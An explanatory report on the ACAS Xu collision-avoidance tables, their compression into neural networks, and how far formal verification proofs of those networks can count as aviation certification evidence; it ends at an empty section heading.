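# Neural network proofs as certification evidence for ACAS Xu and other learned avionics

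## What are ACAS Xu, its tables and the networks that compress them?

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks aircraft near a drone and, when one becomes a threat, issues an instruction to turn, climb or descend. It chooses the instruction using very large tables of numbers that engineers compute in advance. In 2016 a group from Stanford University, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory showed that a neural network about a thousandth the size of the tables for turns could reproduce them fairly closely. A later version, split into 45 small networks, became the standard test case for programs that prove how a neural network behaves over a whole region of inputs.

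Such proofs interest the aviation industry because authorities want strong evidence before they let software steer an aircraft, and the usual evidence is hard to produce for software that learned its behaviour from data. How much of the missing evidence a proof can supply depends first on what the networks copy, how well they copy it, and whether any aircraft uses them.

### The ACAS X family

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems meant to succeed TCAS II, which large airliners already carry. According to *ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, ACAS Xa is for airliners, Xu for large unmanned aircraft, sXu for small ones and Xr for helicopters and urban air mobility. Unmanned Systems Technology's *UAS Airborne Collision Avoidance System Successfully Tested* (2018) reports that Lincoln Laboratory and the Applied Physics Laboratory developed the software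 for Xa and Xu with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

The standard for the unmanned variant is RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), or DO-386. EUROCAE (2020), the European standards body, issued ED-275 under the same title in the same month. US flight rules assume that someone on board is looking out of the window, but a drone has nobody on board to do so. ACAS Xu therefore helps the aircraft stay well clear of traffic through early, modest changes of course, and gives last-resort guidance when a collision threatens.

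The second volume from EUROCAE describes the algorithm as two modules. One detects and tracks nearby aircraft, and the other resolves threats. The threat resolution module has a vertical part that produces climb and descend advisories and a horizontal part that produces left and right turn advisories. The neural networks copy only the scores behind the horizontal part.

### How engineers compute the tables

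A collision avoidance system must make decisions under uncertainty. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) lists noisy sensors and the variable behaviour of pilots and aircraft among the reasons why a robust system is hard to build. The system must also stay silent most of the time, because an alert disrupts the flight.

The designers modeled this problem as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of repeated decisions with random outcomes. *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos) outlines the method, which divides the continuous range of situations into a grid and finds the best strategy by dynamic programming. A state describes an encounter at one moment, and an action is an advisory. For every state and action, a model of aircraft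 motion gives the probability of each possible next state. A cost function assigns a large penalty to a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft are closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and a small penalty to an alert.

Write Q(s, a) for the expected total cost of issuing advisory a in state s and choosing as well as possible ever after. Then

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

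where c is the immediate cost, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the minimum runs over the advisories a′ available there. Dynamic programming solves this by working backwards. It begins with states whose outcome is settled, computes the states that lead into them, and carries on until every point of the grid has a score for every advisory. An alert wins only where the collisions it can be expected to prevent cost more than the alert does.

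The resulting strategy is the best one for the model, but not necessarily for real flight. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that earlier logic assumed pilots respond deterministically to all alerts, and that departures from this assumption in flight can degrade safety. Any errors in a table carry over to a network trained on it.

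Seven variables make up a state in the horizontal tables. Five describe the encounter as seen from above:

- ρ, the distance from the ownship (the aircraft that carries the system) to the intruder (the other aircraft);
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the ownship's heading;
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's heading;
- the ownship's speed;
- the intruder's speed.

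The sixth, τ, is the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The seventh is the previous advisory, which the system needs to keep its advice consistent from one second to the next. There are five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to the left or right at 3 degrees per second.

In operation, a filter turns the noisy sensor measurements into several possible states, each with a weight. For each advisory, the system adds up the weighted scores across these states, then picks the advisory with the best total. The sizes of the scores therefore matter as well as their order, which limited the ways to compress the tables.

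### Why two gigabytes is too much

The grid has 120 million states. With five scores for each, the table holds 600 million numbers and takes up more than 2 GB. This table is a reduced version of the one that dynamic programming produces, which takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers thin out the larger table by a factor of 180 in areas where the scores vary smoothly.

Two gigabytes of tables would fit easily on a phone but are a problem on an aircraft. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so a solution should run on hardware that already has approval. They know of no formal size limit, but suggest that anything under 120 MB would do.

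Conventional methods did not achieve that. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the first paper on the subject, Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried a scheme named origami, which folds the table along its symmetries and merges parts that are nearly alike. The most accurate version changed the best advisory in only 0.34% of states but still needed 812.6 MB. The smallest version needed 172.7 MB, still above the 120 MB mark, and changed the best advisory in 11.61% of states. Decision trees of up to 100 MB fit, but they picked a different advisory from the table in over 6% of states.

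### Compression by neural network

A neural network replaces the stored numbers with a formula. Training adjusts the formula's constants, called weights and biases, until it returns roughly the score that the table holds for each state. Julian and his co-authors used a network with about 600,000 constants, which takes up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the size of the original table.

Training the network to minimise mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between its scores and the table's, works badly because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores. A small error can therefore change which advisory is chosen. Suppose the lowest score wins, and the table gives a weak left turn 10.0 and clear of conflict 10.2. A network that returns 10.15 and 10.05 is off by 0.15 on each score and chooses the wrong advisory. It has the same mean squared error as a network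 that returns 9.85 and 10.35, which chooses the right one.

The remedy was an asymmetric loss function, which multiplies the squared error when the network makes the best advisory look worse than it is or another advisory look better. The multiplier is four times as large for the best advisory as for the others, because every state has one best advisory and four others. Small errors then tend to widen the gap between the best advisory and the second best. With the asymmetric loss, the network matched the table's advisory in 90 to 94% of the states where the table called for a turn, compared with 72 to 74% with the plain squared error.

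Compression changed the best advisory in 2.07% of all states according to the first paper, and in 2.02% according to the journal version. That is about 2.4 million of the 120 million grid states. The turning advisories go wrong in 6 to 10% of cases, so the low average must come from the many states in which the right answer is to do nothing. Julian and colleagues also found in 2016 that the order of the best two advisories changed in 23.83% of states, which matters in a system that adds up scores over several possible states.

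The designers cared more about performance in simulated flight. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the single large network did better than the table on all three safety and operational measures, with an NMAC probability of 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ against 1.546 × 10⁻⁴. This is probably because the table jumps between nearest grid points, while the network is a continuous function and interpolates more smoothly. The 2016 paper cautions, though later accounts tend to omit this, that the encounter set concentrated on near misses and that broader sets might give different alert rates.

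The large network's one serious drawback was that it took 50 times as long as a table lookup. The system runs on old processors and must finish within one second, and it may have to handle 30 intruders with several weighted states each. The designers therefore divided the table by previous advisory and by τ and trained a small network for each part, so that the system consults only the relevant network at any moment. This reduced the runtime to slightly less than the table's.

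The small networks needed some repair before they performed well. Julian and colleagues tested successive versions in 10 million simulated encounters, against a table that had meanwhile been through an update:

| Horizontal logic | P(NMAC) | P(alert) | P(reversal of a turn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6705 | 0.0270 |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5668 | 0.0475 |
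| 45 networks, one penalty taken out of the training data | 1.564 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6098 | 0.0435 |
| 45 networks, also trained with run-time adjustments in view | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6513 | 0.0314 |

The first version led to a quarter more near mid-air collisions than the table, although its advisories looked good when the designers plotted them next to the table's. One cause was a penalty that the table applies to the "clear of conflict" advisory in a band of states with sharp edges. The network is a continuous function, so it could not reproduce the jump at those edges, and training it to fit them made it less accurate elsewhere. The designers removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output with a separate formula. The other cause was that the system adjusts the scores at run time, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too early. The asymmetric loss had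 widened the gaps between scores so much that these adjustments no longer had their full effect, so the designers changed the training to allow for them.

The final version matches the table on near mid-air collisions (a 1.4% difference, reported without error bars) but reverses its turns about a sixth more often. Ordinary software still has to add the penalty, make the adjustments and combine the weighted states before an advisory reaches the aircraft.

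### One network, exactly

The networks that researchers have verified come from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the first verifier able to handle them. A verifier is a program that proves a property of a network, finds a counterexample, or gives up. Each network takes five inputs: the distance ρ in feet, the angles θ and ψ in radians, and the two speeds in feet per second. It has six hidden layers of 50 units each, 300 in all, and returns five scores, one for each advisory.

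Every hidden unit does the same simple thing. It multiplies each value from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products, adds a bias, and passes the sum through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

The ReLU leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The output layer also computes weighted sums but doesn't apply the ReLU. The whole network is therefore piecewise linear, which verifiers use. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the five scores are linear functions of the five inputs.

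The count of constants follows from the layer sizes:

- from the inputs to the first hidden layer, 5 × 50 weights and 50 biases, or 300;
- between successive hidden layers, five times 50 × 50 weights and 50 biases, or 12,750;
- from the last hidden layer to the outputs, 50 × 5 weights and 5 biases, or 255.

Each network contains 13,305 constants. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and the nine values at which the designers fixed τ (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds). Together they contain 598,725 constants, almost as many as the single large network, and take up 2.4 MB at four bytes per constant.

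In these networks a score is a cost, so the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. In the journal version by Julian and colleagues, scores are rewards and the highest is chosen. Its 45 networks have 45 units in each layer and about 11,000 constants per network. They are closely related to the networks in *Reluplex*, but a proof about one set does not apply to the other.

### What counts as certification evidence

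A manufacturer that wants approval for a piece of avionics must show the certification authority that it has met a list of objectives. A means of compliance is a method the authority accepts for showing this. Certification evidence is the material the manufacturer submits, such as requirements, reviews, analyses and test results. How much evidence the authority expects depends on the design assurance level, a grade from A to E. Level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, and level E where it would have no effect on safety.

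DO-178C is the accepted guidance for software. According to EUROCAE, the ACAS Xu standard requires compliance with it, and with DO-254 for electronic hardware. Under DO-178C, engineers write down what the software must do, refine this into detailed requirements, trace each of these to the code that implements it, and test the code against them. At the stricter levels, they also measure whether the tests have exercised every part of the code. Engineers must explain any code that traces to no requirement or that no test reaches.

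A trained network can pass through this process without anyone learning much about it. Its code is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, and a handful of inputs will exercise every line. Its behaviour is determined by 13,305 constants, and no engineer can say which requirement a given constant serves. When Julian and colleagues removed the smallest weights from the large network, a few at a time, trying to make it faster, its advisories changed across the whole range of encounters, because a weight in an early layer affects everything after it. In the table, by contrast, each number belongs to one advisory in one state, and an engineer can locate it.

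A network is also harder to test than the table. The table has finitely many entries, so a computer could check them all given enough time, but a network gives an answer for every point in a continuous space, and there are always more points between those tested. Katz and colleagues argue for their method on the grounds that earlier assurance rested on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault between them. A proof covers every point of a region at once. For example, it can show that "clear of conflict" is never the best-scoring advisory for any input in a certain range of head-on encounters. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since drawn up separate objectives for machine-learned components, which it calls learning assurance.

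### Do aircraft fly with these networks?

The standardised ACAS Xu uses tables. The 45 networks are a research prototype, and as far as the published record shows, no authority has certified them and no aircraft has flown with them.

The ACAS Xu standard prescribes the algorithm, but EUROCAE's second volume refers readers elsewhere for "the process of optimizing the lookup tables". An appendix to that volume gives manufacturers an optional way to stretch or shrink the effect of the offline tables. Neither volume's scope statement mentions neural networks.

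NASA's unmanned aircraft Ikhana carried ACAS Xu in a flight test in 2014, two years before the first paper on compressing its tables with a network. The papers on the networks report simulations and proofs. Julian and colleagues wrote in 2016 of "significant certification concerns", and the journal version of their paper called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics "unprecedented". *Reluplex* describes the networks as "an early prototype".

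Published descriptions of the networks help explain the misunderstanding. *Reluplex* also calls them "real-world" and says that they are intended to run on board. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* opens with "Originally, ACAS Xu consisted of a set of lookup tables", which reads as though the tables had since gone. Papers on verifiers usually need the networks only as a benchmark and have little reason to go into their history. *MUC-G4* (2025), for example, introduces them as 45 networks "for testing flight control system safety". The table-based system is still being developed for commercial use. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Detect and Avoid Goes Autonomous* describes a 2024 partnership between Lincoln Laboratory and Merlin Labs that aims at a commercial application.

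The networks are also older than the standard, which came out in December 2020. Researchers trained them on an early prototype of the tables and published proofs about them in 2017. A property that holds for the networks may not hold for the standardised logic, or vice versa. A manufacturer replacing the tables with networks today would have to account for the standard's test suite, which includes files of expected results. The published networks differ from their own tables in about one state in fifty. The test suite does not cover the optional algorithms in the standard's appendix, but even for these the manufacturer has to supply a separate safety case. A neural network would presumably need at least that.

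## What has been proved about the networks, and how?

In 2017 Katz and colleagues stated ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks and checked them with their verifier, Reluplex. Each property states that every input in a given region produces an output satisfying a given condition. Reluplex proved most cases, refuted some and ran out of time on five. Faster verifiers have since settled every case, but the properties cover only a very small part of the networks' possible inputs.

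### The ten properties

Each property gives bounds on the five inputs and a condition on the five scores. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is close, straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. Its bounds are:

- distance ρ between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- direction θ between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, which is within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead;
- relative heading ψ of at least 3.10 radians, which is within 2.4 degrees of the opposite course;
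- ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second;
- intruder speed of at least 960 feet per second.

The condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The network advises the option with the lowest score, so it must advise a turn, though the property doesn't specify which one. The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three are for cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for at least 60 seconds. The property presumably excludes them because "clear of conflict" may well be the right advisory in those cases.

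Property 8 applies to a single network, the one for a previous advisory of "weak left" and a τ of 100 seconds. Its bounds are:

- distance ρ between 0 and 60,760 feet, or ten nautical miles;
- direction θ between −π and −0.75π radians, which is behind the ownship and to its right;
- relative heading ψ between −0.1 and 0.1 radians, which is nearly the same course;
- both speeds between 600 and 1,200 feet per second.

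The condition requires either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score. The network may therefore continue the turn or end it, but not reverse or strengthen it.

Katz and colleagues chose the properties themselves, and their paper cites no requirements document for them. Two of the five authors, Julian and Kochenderfer, had worked on the networks and knew how the advisories should look. The group wanted to show that the networks give no unnecessary turns, no stray advisories inside a region of uniform ones, and no strong turns when τ is large. Designers usually check these properties on a plot that colours each intruder position by the best advisory, but a plot shows only a finite set of samples.

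### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

A verifier proves a property by searching for a violation and showing that there is none. For property 3, Reluplex looks for an input within the bounds at which no other advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict".

The bounds, the weighted sums in each layer and the comparisons between scores in this search are all linear equations or inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, can find values that satisfy them or show that none exist. Only the ReLUs are nonlinear. Reluplex therefore gives each hidden unit two variables, b for the sum that enters the ReLU and f for the value that leaves it, and adds the constraint f = max(0, b).

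The paper illustrates the method on a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, y = f₁ + f₂

Katz and colleagues describe the network's output as identical to its input. That is true for positive inputs, but for negative inputs these equations give −x, so the network computes the absolute value of x.

Suppose the question is whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex sets every variable to zero and repairs whatever is wrong, one thing at a time:

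| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ is not max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ is not −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

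The search ends with x = 0.5, which answers the question. If the property had been that the output stays below 0.5, this input would be the counterexample. (The program keeps track of broken equations through auxiliary variables that must return to zero, but the repairs are the same.)

Repair alone cannot show that a solution does not exist. Suppose the question is now whether any input between −1 and 1 gives an output of at least 1.5. None does, because the absolute value never exceeds 1, but each repair breaks something else and the search could go on forever. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU. After five it performs a case split, which divides the problem in two:

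- If the first unit is active, then b₁ ≥ 0 and f₁ = b₁. So x lies between 0 and 1, b₂ is zero or negative, f₂ is 0, and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If the first unit is inactive, then b₁ ≤ 0 and f₁ = 0. So x lies between −1 and 0, and y = −x, which is again at most 1.

Both cases are now linear, and the output stays below 1.5 in each, which proves the bound for every input between −1 and 1.

### Why the problem is hard, and why 300 units were manageable

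Each of the 300 hidden units in an ACAS Xu network can be active or inactive, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues show that the verification problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but a method that always found solutions quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems with no known fast method.

A counterexample is quick to check because one only has to run the network on it. To show that finding one is hard, the authors turn a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of which names three true-or-false variables or their negations. The task is to choose values that make at least one item in every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with items q₁, q₂ and q₃:

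1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result is 1 if any of the three items is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The negation of a variable q is 1 − q. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the verifier must determine whether the sum can equal n. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

The construction must also exclude input values strictly between 0 and 1. The expression printed in the paper does not do this, because it is zero at one half and the stated condition allows zero. The result still holds because x − max(0, 2x − 1) can be used instead. For inputs from 0 to 1, this expression is zero only at 0 and 1.

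NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the ACAS Xu networks were far from it, mainly because of bound tightening. The small network shows how this works. If y must be at least 1.5 and f₂ can be at most 1, then f₁ must be at least 0.5, so the first unit is active and x is at least 0.5. By the same reasoning, f₂ is at least 0.5, so x is at most −0.5. Reluplex reaches this contradiction without a case split.

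On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often needed to split on about 10% of the ReLUs before the tightened bounds made further splits unnecessary. The maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks for each property, ranged from 21 to 69. When an early split caused a contradiction, the program could undo several later splits at once.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Five of them had four hours for each of eight simple questions about two of the networks. Two solvers answered none, two answered two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. Earlier verifiers written for neural networks had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

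### What Reluplex proved

The results for the ten properties were:

| | Situation and requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder: the score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead, head-on: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved |
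| 4 | Slower intruder close ahead on the same course: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted |
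| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |

Counting each network separately gives 171 cases, of which Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and left 5 unsettled. The settled cases took about ten days of computing, nearly half of it on property 1.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, meaning that the best advisory stays the same for all inputs within a distance δ of a chosen point. They tested five arbitrary points on one network, and at three of them the advisory was constant for every δ tried, up to 0.1. Near each of the other two, Reluplex found an input with a different advisory at a δ of 0.05 but none at 0.025. They also defined a global version, which compares every pair of nearby inputs, but could prove it only for small networks.

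### Faster verifiers

Later verifiers mostly compute the range of outputs that a whole region of inputs can produce, rather than searching for a single bad input. If that range is too wide to settle the question, they split the region or the problem into pieces.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, which splits the input ranges into smaller ones. In the small network above, inputs between −1 and 1 give f₁ and f₂ between 0 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic puts y between 0 and 2, which does not rule out 1.5. If ReluVal splits the input range at zero, one unit is inactive in each half, and y is at most 1 in both. Where it can, ReluVal also keeps its ranges narrow by expressing bounds as formulas in the inputs instead of as plain numbers. It first splits the input that affects the output most. Splitting suits the ACAS Xu networks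 because they have only five inputs.

ReluVal checked property 6 in 47 seconds, while Reluplex took 220,331 seconds. It finished property 7 in about two and a half hours, where Reluplex had timed out after a day. It was hardly faster on property 2. Part of the gain came from hardware, since ReluVal ran in parallel on 16 processor cores and Reluplex did not run in parallel.

The same paper compared ReluVal with a common search for bad inputs that starts from a random point and follows the slope of the network's output. On 40 cases that all had counterexamples, ReluVal found all 40. The search found 24 from 50 starting points and only 6 from 10, so a tester who relied on it would have passed many faulty cases.

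ReluVal's successor, Neurify, was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal, according to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018). Marabou, which replaced Reluplex, came from many of the same researchers and also works by solving constraints. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) ran several tools on properties 1 to 4 and found Marabou more efficient than Reluplex. ReluVal outperformed both on some properties, such as property 1, but could be very slow on others, such as property 2. New work still builds on Reluplex. For example, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) is a framework for convolutional networks, the kind used on images.

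The verifier nnenum computes how the network transforms the whole input region, layer by layer. It represents the region as a star set, a flat-sided shape that stays easy to describe after each weighted sum. Where a ReLU would bend the shape, nnenum can split it in two and track both pieces exactly. It first uses coarser shapes that need no splitting, and switches to exact ones only when the coarse result is inconclusive.

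α,β-CROWN encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For an input between −1 and 1, the value of max(0, x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. The sum of these two upper lines is exactly 1, which proves that y stays below 1.5 without any cutting or splitting. On larger networks the lines leave gaps, so the tool adjusts their slopes to tighten the bounds (the α in its name) and builds any case splits into the bounds as well (the β). Graphics processors can do these calculations for thousands of subproblems at once.

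### ACAS Xu in the verification competition

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The 2025 edition still included the ACAS Xu networks, and α,β-CROWN won overall, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

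Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give detailed results for ACAS Xu. The benchmark has 186 cases, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three tools settled all of them, finding that 139 hold and 47 do not:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 100% |
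| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 98.9% |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 98.4% |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 98.4% |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 49.5% |

In nine years, verification time has fallen from days to at most a couple of minutes per case. The work also no longer requires a specialised team. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the verification tool Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows customers how to run the same checks in a commercial product.

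The benchmark is not trivial, however. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property from linear bounds without splitting. It settled only half the cases. A few tools, including nnenum, also gave wrong answers, which matters to anyone who wants to use such results as evidence.

Some of the 47 violations are not faults. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, including 15 cases that Katz and colleagues left out. Among these are the checks of property 3 on the three networks for which giving no alert may be correct. If the proofs from 2017 are correct, at most 39 of the original 171 cases can be violations. That total counts the 36 refutations, minus two that later turned out to be false, plus the five cases that timed out. At least eight of the 47 violations must therefore come from the added cases.

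With the old benchmark solved, the 2026 competition added two new benchmarks based on ACAS Xu, named "isomorphic" and "monotonic", with 50 cases each. Both use a new format that can express properties of several networks at once, or of one network run on several inputs. The organisers had not yet received descriptions of the two benchmarks when they wrote their report.

### A collision-avoidance network that had flown

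*Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* (Liu, Cofer and Osipychev, 2023) examines a network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties. Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, it had no table to learn from. The network steers an aircraft similar to a Cessna 208 Caravan around an intruder and back to its route. It has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output, the rate of turn. It had already been flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft.

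The simulator penalised the network whenever the aircraft came closer than 2,000 metres. Liu and colleagues wanted to check whether the network keeps this distance, but the general question about behaviour over time is undecidable: no algorithm can answer it in every case. They instead examined what the network does when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart. If both fly at the same speed, with the intruder on a given side, the distance shrinks when the ownship turns by more than the difference between their headings. The ownship can turn at most three degrees in a second, so its choice can affect this only when the headings differ by less than three degrees. This reduces the question to linear constraints, which Marabou can handle.

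Marabou found violations at every intruder angle tested between 0 and 180 degrees. In each, the ownship could have kept its distance, but the network selected a turn that brought the two aircraft closer. In five of six simple encounters, such as a head-on approach or an intruder overtaking from behind, the network's output could differ from what was expected. In a robustness test, a change of 0.02 in the scaled inputs could switch a strong left turn to a right turn.

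They attribute the violations to the simulator, which rarely produced these situations and so gave the network little chance to learn from them. A verifier found the problem with a few well-chosen queries after the flight test had missed it. However, each violation concerns a single moment, so it does not show that the aircraft would have gone on to collide.

### How much of the input space one property covers

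A property holds only within its bounds. To see how narrow these are, take the ranges in property 7 as the full input space of a network and compare them with those in property 3:

| Input | Width in property 3 | Full width | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ρ | 300 ft | 60,760 ft | 0.0049 |
| Direction θ | 0.12 rad | 6.28 rad | 0.0191 |
| Relative heading ψ | 0.0416 rad | 6.28 rad | 0.0066 |
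| Ownship speed | 220 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 0.2 |
| Intruder speed | 240 ft/s | 1,200 ft/s | 0.2 |

The product of the five shares is about 2.5 parts in 100 million. Some of the other properties cover much more of the input space. Property 7 covers the whole input space of its one network, property 8 about a thousandth, property 6 about a two-thousandth, and properties 1 and 2 about a five-thousandth. Property 4 covers a region with no volume, because it fixes the relative heading at zero.

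The 2017 Reluplex proofs cover about 0.02% of the combined input space of the 45 networks, with each network weighted equally. Nearly all of that coverage comes from property 1, which limits the score for "clear of conflict" but doesn't determine which advisory the network selects. The proofs that do restrict the selected advisory cover about 0.0012% of the space.

These figures are a poor guide to importance, partly because volume depends on the choice of coordinates. Measuring the intruder's position by area on a map instead of by distance and angle reduces the share for property 3 to about 1.4 parts in a billion. Dangerous encounters are also concentrated in a small part of the space, so a small region there could matter more than a large one elsewhere.

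Property 3 looks like such a region, but its aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time the strongest turn moves the ownship about 20 feet sideways, far short of the 500 feet needed to avoid a near mid-air collision. If the aircraft are at the same height, no horizontal advisory can help any more. In property 4, the ownship is catching up with a slower intruder and has three to nine seconds left, enough for a turn to make some difference. Property 4 is arguably the more useful of the two, even though it has zero volume.

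### Is the list complete?

Katz and colleagues used the ten properties to test their method, and the list is not a specification of safe behaviour. For 40 of the 45 networks, it contains nothing beyond properties 1 to 4. Only properties 3, 4, 5 and 9 require a turn, and in all four the intruder flies within 2.4 degrees of the ownship's course or its opposite. A network could issue no alert for any intruder crossing from the side and still satisfy all ten.

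The ReluVal paper added five properties, but nothing shows when such a list is complete. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues started from a definition of safety instead. For each advisory, they worked out the region where the system can safely issue it, approximated the region's edges with straight lines so that Reluplex could handle them, and checked whether the network ever gives the advisory outside that region. They found thousands of counterexamples. These do not carry over to the original 45 networks, because the networks in the study learned from a notional policy made for research. The method does carry over, and it avoids the need for a complete list of properties, but it depends on the definition of safety being right.

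### What a counterexample means

When a verifier reports a counterexample, an engineer should first run the network on it, because rounding errors can produce false ones. Two of the 35 refutations of property 2 were false for this reason. A real violation has several possible explanations, which call for different responses.

The network may have learned badly. Property 8 failed because the network's output differed from its table at the input Reluplex found. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to remove it by retraining. The counterexample can serve as a new training example, as Liu and colleagues also suggest for theirs. But retraining changes the weights, so every earlier proof about that network has to be run again.

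In other cases the property is wrong. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never score worst when the intruder is distant and slow, and it failed on 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues judged the networks' behavior acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. A network whose previous advisory was a turn may therefore prefer another turn even when the intruder is far away. This explanation may well be right, but Katz and colleagues reached it after seeing the result. If applicants could drop any property that failed, the remaining proofs would provide little evidence, so a certification authority would want to see the reasons for dropping one.

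The input may also never occur in flight. In one of the ReluVal paper's tests, both aircraft fly at a speed of 10, far below the minimum of 100 for the ownship in property 7. In the networks' usual unit, feet per second, 10 is about six knots. ReluVal proved the expected "strong right" advisory for intruders up to 6,402 feet away and found counterexamples beyond that, but no ordinary aeroplane could fly slowly enough to encounter them.

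Impossible inputs are harder to recognise when each value is plausible by itself. In the network that Liu and colleagues studied, two of the distances and one of the angles must satisfy a trigonometric relation, so most combinations of the three cannot exist. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so they had to fix the angle in each run to exclude impossible combinations. The previous advisory causes a similar difficulty in ACAS Xu. Property 2 includes states in which the system has just ordered a strong turn to avoid an intruder that is more than nine nautical miles away and moving at 36 knots or less. Whether the system could ever reach such a state depends on its earlier advisories, which a proof about a single network output does not cover.

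## Do the proofs show that aircraft stay apart?

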